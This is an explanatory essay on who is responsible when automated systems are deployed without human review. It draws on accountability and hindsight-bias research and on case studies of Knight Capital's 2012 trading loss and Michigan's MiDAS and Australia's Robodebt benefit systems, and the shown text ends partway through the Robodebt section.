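# Human review before automated systems are deployed: who decides, and what it costs to skip the decision

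## What review before deployment is, and why skipping it counts as a decision

An automated system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person acting on each one. Such systems place share orders, calculate welfare payments, sort insurance claims and write other software. The term covers both fixed rules that a programmer wrote decades ago and AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human approval between steps. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise covers both systems that run on predefined rules and those that use machine learning. An organisation using either kind faces the same question of whether anyone checks the system before it goes live.

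A system is deployed when it starts to affect real people, money or live computer systems, which can happen well before a product launch. A company that lets an unfinished tool change files on its own servers has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it.

Pre-deployment review is a check of a system, or of a change to it, before it takes effect, by people with the power to stop it. Advice from people who cannot refuse a deployment does not count as review. Whoever is entitled to permit or refuse a deployment holds the release authority, and in many organisations it is hard to say who that is.

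### Three kinds of check

When UK school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades based on their schools' past results. People could check such a system at three points. In pre-deployment review, statisticians could test the formula on earlier years' pupils before results day, with the power to hold the results back. In run-time oversight, a person watches or approves individual outputs while the system operates. For example, a teacher could look at each calculated grade before the school issued it and change the ones that looked wrong. In an appeal, a pupil could complain about a grade after receiving it, but the appeal may succeed only after the university place has gone to someone else.

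About 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Before the algorithm went live, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review it, but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, and neither the group nor the Society could stop its deployment.

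The three checks differ in who does the work and how often. Reviewers examine the rule once, before deployment. Run-time oversight requires work on every case. An appeal leaves the work to the person harmed by an error, who must first notice it, and people do not always know that software made the decision about them.

The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential stage because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That seems right when the operator has time to look and the standing to object, but the same briefing gives reasons why operators often have neither. They fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, feel unqualified to challenge it, and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. A person who sees one case at a time is also badly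 placed to notice a fault that only shows up across thousands of cases.

### The argument

The case for review before deployment, and for treating its absence as somebody's choice, rests on four premises.

1. An automated system repeats one error across every case it handles.
2. Someone with the right knowledge can find many such errors beforehand.
3. The check usually costs less than the expected loss.
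4. Where nobody holds the decision to release, the default is to deploy.

If all four are true, then skipping review is a choice with foreseeable costs, and someone should answer for it.

The point about repetition is easy to mistake for the claim that software errs more often than people do. It may well err less. Suppose that an agency settles 100,000 claims a year, and that its caseworkers slip, independently of one another, on one claim in a hundred. They will get about 1,000 claims wrong, scattered across the office. Now suppose that a program does the work instead, and that there is one chance in a hundred that its central rule is wrong for everybody. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 1,000. But ninety-nine times out of a hundred the actual number is zero, and the other time it is 100,000. Checking one caseworker's decision removes at most one error, while finding the wrong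 rule before deployment removes all of them. (Real systems are messier than this. A fault usually hits only the cases that share some feature, and the output of an AI model can vary from one run to the next.)

Reviewers can often find such errors in advance if they look in the right place, which may not be the code. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process that begins when the system is commissioned and runs through design, the choice of data and testing to the effects on people. They argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in assumptions that nobody questioned. A benefits specialist may spot in an afternoon a problem that a software tester would miss. Some faults appear only in use, so review can catch many errors but not all, and systems still need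 oversight while they run. The EDPS cites the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla in autopilot mode, which failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, a combination that was rare in its training data.

The premise about cost is the most open to dispute. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely a fault is, how much harm it would do and how likely the reviewer is to find it, and nobody knows any of these with much precision before deployment. Delaying a good system also harms the people it would have helped. A firm that releases hundreds of small changes a day, each of which it can reverse in minutes, could reasonably decide that having a person read every one is a poor use of that person's time. The premise therefore depends heavily on the word "usually", and it is much safer to assume for systems that affect many people in ways that are hard to undo.

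A project normally has a launch date, a budget and someone whose job is to release it, so the system goes live unless someone acts to stop it. Organisations could arrange this differently. New medicines, for example, stay off the market until a regulator approves them. Most software has no such approval step unless its owner adds one, and control over it slips away "one delegation at a time", as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

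### When nobody decides

One objection to the conclusion is that no one chose to skip review if the question never came up.

Political scientists met a version of this problem in the 1960s while studying who held power in American towns. They usually looked at the decisions a town made and who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, thought this method missed half of the subject, since some matters never reach the point of decision. They described a nondecision-making situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. They called this tilt in the system the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider.

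Their example came from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its affairs by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. They decided to say nothing, so no town leader ever had a complaint to rule on. It is easy to imagine the same silence at a software company where everyone knows that people who hold up a launch suffer for it.

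Bachrach and Baratz distinguish a nondecision from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide", so not every skipped review should be called a choice. A manager who considers a review and drops it has made a decision in the ordinary sense. If the idea never comes up in an office, nobody there has weighed it. Simply forgetting a review isn't a nondecision in their sense, which requires a latent issue, such as an engineer's worry, and something about the workplace that keeps it from coming up for a decision.

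They also anticipated the complaint that nobody can observe a nonevent, and replied that a researcher can observe the latent issue and the bias that holds it down, even if the nondecision itself is invisible. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique in the same journal, held that their approach "does not aid empirical analysis" and encourages a concern with minutiae. The difficulty is smaller for software than it was for town politics, because a deployment has a date. An investigator can establish whether anyone checked the system before that date, though showing why nobody did remains hard.

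In the scheme that Cobbe and colleagues take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an actor answers for something by giving an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, that can impose consequences. It can be hard to tell which actor should answer, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, began from the fact that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the article, calls the task "difficult even in principle".

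In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) rejected both blaming the leader and blaming the organisation as a whole. He observed that leaders who ritually "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for the people who acted. Blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or lets them all off. Thompson instead proposed testing whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted without ignorance or compulsion.

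A missing review is an omission, and most of the excuses people in organisations give, which Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility*, could be given for it. "If I hadn't approved it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when it is negligent. An executive who could not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake should still have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. "I had no choice" generally means that the options were unpleasant. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and a manager with a deadline has more freedom to choose than the captain did.

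Thompson conceded that this has limits, because the sum of every individual's share of the fault still looks small beside a large disaster. He therefore turned from responsibility for outcomes to responsibility for design. People who know that a structure is defective, and have the power to change it, can be answerable for leaving it alone. He wanted organisations to name independent, well-informed overseers to watch the structure itself. He noted the irony that this creates more hands, and also that independence and knowledge are hard to combine, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to depend on it.

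If someone considered a review and decided to skip it, that person made the choice. If nobody considered one, the people who should answer for the omission are those who could have ensured the question came up, by writing a rule that required review or giving someone the authority to refuse deployment. They may not have chosen this particular deployment, but they were in charge of the process that allowed it.

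### What "predictable" has to mean

Almost everything looks predictable after a disaster, so the word needs a strict definition. A failure was predictable if someone could have identified the type of fault from records that predate the failure. These records could include a test report, an internal memo, or a published account of the same fault in a similar system, but not an expert's explanation afterwards that the danger was obvious.

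The reason for such strictness is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, which was untrue for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been on the evidence in the passage.

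Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Students who had read, falsely, that the Gurkhas won put the chance of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the ending. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still overestimated what they would have known.

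The effect is well known, but its size is less settled than that suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. A 2021 attempt with 890 participants succeeded, and the other two, including one from 2025, failed. Dated records are useful whether the bias is large or small, because a document from before the event is better evidence of what people knew than anyone's memory of it.

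Dated records do not remove the problem entirely. Fischhoff also found that knowing the ending changed which facts people thought important. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed highly relevant to readers who believed the British had won, but much less so to those who believed they had lost. An investigator searching a full archive after a disaster faces the same temptation. Any large organisation constantly produces warnings, most of them about things that never happen, and it is easy to pick out the one that came true. In *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning*, Henriksen and Kaplan pointed out that investigations of medical error run a similar risk.

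A failure was predictable if the earlier warning was specific enough for a reviewer to know what to look for. "Software has bugs" is too general, because it would make every software failure predictable. "The program miscalculates when a claimant's income varies from week to week" is specific enough. This test can wrongly clear an organisation that records nothing, because it will look as if it could have known nothing. The lack of records may not be deliberate. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system do not think to write down how they did so.

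Outcome bias, which is related to hindsight bias, is the tendency to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran a well-known experiment on it with 692 participants. This bias makes lucky organisations' decisions look better than they were. If two firms release equally untested systems and only one system works, the firm that released it did not make a better decision than the other.

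### How a review fails to happen

"There was no review" can describe quite different events, and they point to different people.

| Form of failure | What happens | Whose choice it was |
|---|---|---|
| Never required | No rule calls for a check and nobody proposes one | Those who could have written the rule |
| Removed | The organisation had a check and took it out | Those who took it out |
| Nominal | A person signs without the time, information or power to refuse | Those who set the conditions for signing |
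| Overruled | A reviewer objects and someone with more authority deploys anyway | The person who overruled |
| Bypassed | A rule calls for a check and staff deploy without it | The staff, and those who left the way round open |
| Outpaced | Systems or changes arrive faster than reviewers can check them | Those who set the pace and the number of reviewers |
| Waived on record | A named official permits staff to skip a required check | That official |

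These forms overlap: a review that cannot keep pace tends to become nominal, since signing is the quickest way to clear a queue. A recorded waiver, unlike the other forms, need not be a fault. An official who releases an urgent security fix without review, and signs the decision, may be acting sensibly, and if the fix goes wrong, everyone knows whom to ask. The problem of many hands is worst where no rule ever required a check, because there may be no document and no name.

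Four questions help to sort out any particular case: who could have stopped the deployment, what people knew beforehand, what a check would have required, and who was held accountable afterwards. The last is often the hardest to settle from official reports, because an inquiry may name nobody even when somebody was responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 stated that its aim was not to assign individual blame, and Thompson complained that its report described failures of management without saying who did what, in phrases such as "information was not shared".

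Inquiries also create a selection problem. Official bodies investigated Thompson's own examples (the September 11 attacks, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007) because something had gone badly wrong. Nobody appoints a commission to study a program that went live unchecked and worked, or holds hearings about a reviewer who found a wrong rule and had it fixed within days. Well-documented cases of unreviewed deployment are therefore not a random sample. They can show how a fault got through and whether someone could have caught it with reasonable effort and expense, but not how often unreviewed systems fail, because most of those systems left no public trace.

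## Knight Capital, 2012: new trading code that no second person checked

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the technician's work, and the firm had no rule requiring anyone to. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US stock markets, settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

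### An old function and a reused flag

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of that trading went through SMARS, an order router that sent orders to exchanges at high speed. SMARS received "parent" orders from other Knight systems and split them into smaller "child" orders. If a parent order was for 10,000 shares, SMARS sent out child orders until it had bought all 10,000. Without a running count of the shares already bought, a router like this would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

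The trouble started with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 programmers moved the share counter from Power Peg to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. That disabled the counter for Power Peg, so any order that reached the function would produce child orders without end. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, and the fault went unnoticed because the function was not in use.

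In 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A "yes" would send the order to the new code on a server with the new software, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old software.

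Knight had little time to prepare because the exchange launched the scheme on 1 August, only a month after winning approval for it (Gandel, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, 2012). Knight also had a commercial reason to be ready, since the exchange hoped to win back trading from firms like Knight, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). There is no direct evidence that haste caused the mistake.

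### The deployment

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server. No second technician reviewed the work, and nobody realised that the eighth server lacked the new code and still had Power Peg. Knight had no written procedures for developing or deploying code in SMARS, although other groups at the firm had procedures that whoever ran SMARS could have borrowed. The SEC did not name that person or anyone else with the authority to hold the release back.

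Engineers release software in stages so that they can catch a fault on the first few machines before updating the rest. This was little help to Knight because the seven updated servers worked, and the eighth could do no harm until flagged orders arrived on 1 August.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* tells a more detailed story, drawn from public sources and insiders' accounts. Its author calls the story second- or third-hand. In this version, the new code had passed review and automated tests. The operations team then installed it with a script that one person had written for convenience. One server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, but the script skipped it and reported success. The team also tried some retail orders on a live server, which happened to be one with the new software. Nobody has confirmed this account, and it gives the number of servers as ten, while the SEC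 gives eight. If it is right, people at Knight checked the code, but nobody checked that it had reached every machine.

### The morning of 1 August

The eighth server triggered warnings before it caused losses. Some customers had sent orders for pre-market trading, and from 8:01 a.m. these caused an internal system to send e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

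The losses came from 212 other customer orders, which Knight had received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction. Power Peg, running at first only on the eighth server, kept sending child orders for each one it processed, even after the market had filled the parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not send this information to SMARS. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 for each customer order. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had to buy back. The trading affected other investors too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%.

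The exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, as Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Senior staff at Knight could also see a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm could not match to a customer's order. But their monitoring tool did not display account limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had to remember each limit to see that the firm had exceeded it.

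Knight's staff then had to find the cause while the router kept trading. They went through eight sets of software before they identified it, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. The firm had no procedure for serious failures and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

One of their attempts made matters worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old code in place, so incoming orders started Power Peg on those machines too. Going back to the last working version is a standard response to a bad release, but the old version was the dangerous one here because the flag had been reused. Trading volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at six times its recent average, and was close to normal by 10:15, according to the analysis that Silver-Greenberg and colleagues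 described.

### The rule, the certificate and the penalty

Knight already had a legal duty to guard against this sort of accident. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The rule requires brokers that can trade directly on an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

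Before the rule took effect in July 2011, Knight's compliance department reviewed its requirements with business and technology staff and concluded that the firm satisfied them. They mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Later reviews did not cover whether Knight needed controls on deploying code or on unused code left on servers. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to record that they existed.

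In March 2012 the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because the rule required him to certify that the controls and procedures did comply. It accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that Joyce believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

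Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the accident. Joyce was relying on reviews that had never covered a failure in the router, and he could have relied on the same reviews to sign a perfectly worded certificate. Such a certificate is only about as reliable as the testing behind it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises US brokers, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

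Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and deployed software. The penalty was under 3% of the loss from the accident. The first estimate of that loss, $440 million, was more than the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, which The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) put at $289 million. Knight survived through a $400 million rescue that gave outside investors most of the company.

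In its case, the SEC charged the firm but no individuals. Joyce stayed for almost a year and resigned in July 2013, two days after Knight completed a merger with a rival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that the engineer who did the update still worked there in 2016, by which time everyone above him, up to the chief technology officer, had resigned or lost their job. If that is true, the firm blamed the people who could have required a check, roughly in line with Thompson's argument about design.

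### Would a second technician have caught it?

The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. The engineer John Allspaw disputed this reasoning in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013). He argued that in its order, the SEC compared Knight's conduct with the rules, as a regulator should, but did not explain why sensible people acted as they did, including why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code. Allspaw also argued that a review does not guarantee safety. He cited Nancy Leveson, who had chaired a committee on the Space Shuttle's software. NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining that code, and the committee still found gaps.

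The SEC claimed only that this check *could* have worked, and a check that usually catches the fault can be well worth having even if it doesn't guarantee safety. Allspaw's question about the technician's confidence is more serious, because the value of a second person depends on the answer. Suppose a script did report success on every server. A colleague who read the same report would have approved the deployment, while one who logged in to each of the eight machines and checked the installed version would have found the old one within minutes. A procedure that required only a second technician's approval would have allowed either kind of review.

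A program could have done the second of these jobs, checking that all eight copies were identical, better than a person. It would calculate a short fingerprint of the software on each server, compare it with that of the intended version, and block the launch until someone resolved any difference. This takes seconds and is as reliable on the hundredth deployment as on the first. But the program could still skip a server that doesn't respond and report success, as the script reportedly did, so its author has to make it treat a missing response as a failure. Someone also has to request the check. The human reviewer's time is better spent on how the release works as a whole.

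Reusing the flag had made the release unsafe to undo, and neither check would have found this fault in the design. If the technician had updated all eight servers correctly but an unrelated problem had appeared on 1 August, staff might well have gone back to the old version, as they did in reality. With flagged orders still coming in, all eight servers would then have run Power Peg. To find the fault, someone who knew the flag's history had to ask what would happen if the new code were absent. A retest of Power Peg in 2005 could also have exposed the broken counter, and deleting the function in 2003 would have removed the danger.

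### What a limit would have saved

Unlike these checks, a limit on the firm's exposure would have stopped the faulty orders only after they had started, but it would have done so whatever the cause. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If the router had shut off automatically at $500 million, Knight would have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million, assuming losses rise in proportion to the size of the position. At that morning's average pace, the limit would have taken effect in under four minutes, before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

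Knight had parts of such a system. The account in which the positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. One of the firm's trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had nothing similar.

Shutting down a broker also stops customers' genuine orders. Six weeks after the accident, Joyce said in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) that a kill switch should not close a whole firm over a problem in one trading area. That is a good reason to place the limit on the router, but a weak reason to have no limit. Because a limit set too low will also interrupt good trading, somebody has to review the number.

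Records from before the event offer little evidence that the missed server was predictable. The SEC pointed to an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk left test data in a live system and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Allspaw, on Kitchen Soap, saw hindsight bias in picking out this episode afterwards, and he was right as far as the deployment goes, because nobody who read about the test data would have known to count servers. The 97 e-mails were far more specific, but they arrived after the deployment, when they could have helped only run-time oversight.

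The case is much stronger for the missing limit. A commenter on Allspaw's essay, "JC", objected that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, since ten trading firms would give ten different answers about which thresholds were "appropriate". They probably would, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit at all, so the difficulty of choosing one does not excuse it. The rule had been public since November 2010, and anyone who read it with SMARS in mind would have known to ask what stopped the router from spending more than the firm could afford.

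## Michigan and Australia: benefit systems that removed the caseworker

Knight Capital's router made faulty trades for 45 minutes, but the failures in Michigan and Australia lasted much longer. Michigan used a computer program to accuse unemployed people of fraud for 22 months before returning the decision to its staff, and most of the accusations were wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for four years and ended with the government refunding A$746 million. Both governments had taken caseworkers out of the decision and used a bad rule for calculating what people had earned. Bringing the caseworkers back would not necessarily have fixed the rule.

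### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost $47 million. The program searched the agency's database for claims where the worker's information differed from the employer's. It issued a fraud finding for each one without anyone looking at the case, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2015). The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average.

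The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing income-tax refunds. Some of those falsely accused also faced criminal charges.

A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, because fraud requires intent, which neither record shows. The comparison was also unreliable. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job. The agency's calculation would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the eight weeks on benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

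Other errors came from records that MiDAS could not read, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation. Some data from the old mainframe did not transfer properly. Faxed and mailed documents went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not search. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, but the agency still issued a fraud finding against him. At the appeal hearing, the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud.

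### What the state found when it looked again

Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the state to recheck the findings. The first batch covered 22,427 findings that the program had made alone, and 20,965 were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The 93% error rate that made MiDAS notorious comes from this batch.

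The agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). It published the final count in August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

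| Results published | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2017 | Program alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Program, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Program alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| August 2017 | All cases | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

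The rows overlap because the August figures include cases the agency had already reviewed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total of 43,928 reversals, which is consistent with the agency's rounded percentages. If the first batch of 22,427 falls entirely within the final 40,195, about 74% of the other program-only findings were wrong, which would explain the drop from 93% to 85%.

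The agency also seems to have regrouped its cases. In May it counted about 28,000 with some staff involvement, but in August it listed only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, even though the total had risen from roughly 50,000 to 62,784. The agency did not explain the change in its announcement. It may have decided that a clerk's brief contact with a file did not count as an investigation.

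Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This is the best defence of MiDAS, since it suggests that the program often identified real overpayments, but it does not justify penalties of four times the amount, which were for fraud. Some reversals also reflect missing evidence more than proof of innocence, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

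The review covered only people who had not appealed. Another 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the combined total, had gone through appeals. Most of those wrongly accused of fraud therefore never used the one check they still had, and were cleared only when the state reviewed their cases.

### What the staff checks were worth

The difference between 85% and 44% does not show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not send them cases at random or say how it selected them. If the referred cases had stronger evidence of fraud from the start, fewer of those findings would have been wrong even without the investigators' work.

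The comparison could also be unfair to the investigators. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,000 accusations, 850 of them false, and upheld all 150 true ones. A 44% error rate would then mean that they upheld about 118 false accusations and rejected the other 732, catching 86% of the program's errors. If instead only 44% of the accusations they received were false, they may have caught none. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, so experiments on how well people catch a machine's errors are better evidence.

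In these figures, about half of the fraud findings were wrong even after an investigator had looked at the case, so the staff check gave accused people little protection.

The reasons for the reversals help to explain this. In 72% of the staff-involved reversals up to May 2017, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. An investigator who accepted averaging could have checked the sums correctly and still reached the wrong answer. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information when it contacted the claimant, so a phone call before the original decision might have prevented the error. In 5%, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment. The agency acknowledged that it could not support a fraud finding without one, so a competent check should have caught all of these cases.

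### Warnings and consequences in Michigan

The warnings in the public record date from after the launch. On 29 April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out the finding against Kester and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". That July another judge attributed a false finding to the system's "inability to read fact-finding information". Anyone at the agency who read the July ruling would have known what to look for, but the program continued to issue findings without staff for another year. Consultants also reported problems with the converted data in May and September 2014, although they mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency.

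These warnings make the later false findings predictable, but they cannot show that anyone foresaw the problem before October 2013. A small trial would probably have revealed it. Suppose that staff had taken 50 of the program's draft findings at random, opened the files and phoned the claimants. At an error rate of 93%, they would have expected to find 46 or 47 mistakes. Even if only one finding in ten had been wrong, the chance of seeing no mistake in 50 cases would have been about 0.5%. The work might have taken a few people a few weeks. (They would also have needed someone to question the averaging rule, since staff who accepted it would have passed many bad cases.)

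The leaders of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had the power to stop MiDAS from making automatic fraud findings, and the agency did so in August 2015. It kept using MiDAS, but from then on trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case. They contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

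Levin said running the system without staff broke federal law and was "completely reckless" (quoted in Michigan Public's *State review*). The agency's spokesman replied that it had already changed the process and would remain "vigilant in terms of fraud". When the Free Press asked whether the data had transferred properly, he called it a very technical question, noted that most of the leadership had changed since then, and promised an answer that he never gave.

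In January 2017 Michigan moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. Wanda Stokes, whose department oversaw the agency, told the Associated Press (2017) later that month that she felt "horrible about this whole situation". Michelle Beebe, who took over the agency that year, said she wanted to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit". Her approach may have been a sensible way to run a troubled office, but it did not establish who had approved a system that could find people guilty of fraud without anyone reading their files.

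The February 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit made the new practices binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The plaintiffs had sought changes in practice, not money. A separate class action for damages continued in the state courts, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reported at the time.

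By August 2017 the state was refunding $20.8 million. Democratic legislators complained that the refunds left out costs such as court fees and late-payment charges. MIRS News Service cited figures from the legislature's fiscal agency showing that the fund that received fraud penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. MiDAS's errors therefore looked like income in the state's accounts, whereas Knight's errors showed up as losses within the hour. The fund's growth doesn't prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money.

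### How Robodebt created income that nobody earned

Australia pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with the figures employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed most, a compliance officer examined the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Staff handled about 20,000 such files a year.

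Robodebt automated this process and changed the evidence it relied on. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the system prompted people to go online and explain any discrepancy. If they did not respond, failed to explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period under review.

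A person might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, lose the job, and claim benefit for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income while on benefit. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income 13 times. In a simplified case where the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 cancels it completely, the system would calculate a debt of A$6,500 for a person who owes nothing, and the department could add a 10% penalty of A$650.

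The yearly total is correct, which made the mistake hard for recipients to spot. Honest people who were asked to confirm that they had earned A$26,000 that year would say yes, without being warned that their answer would be used to raise a debt. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system could have spread the money over only the first 13 fortnights, and no debt would have arisen. But employers could name the whole tax year as the period of employment, and often did. Even with accurate dates, averaging misstates the fortnightly income of anyone whose hours change from one fortnight to the next.

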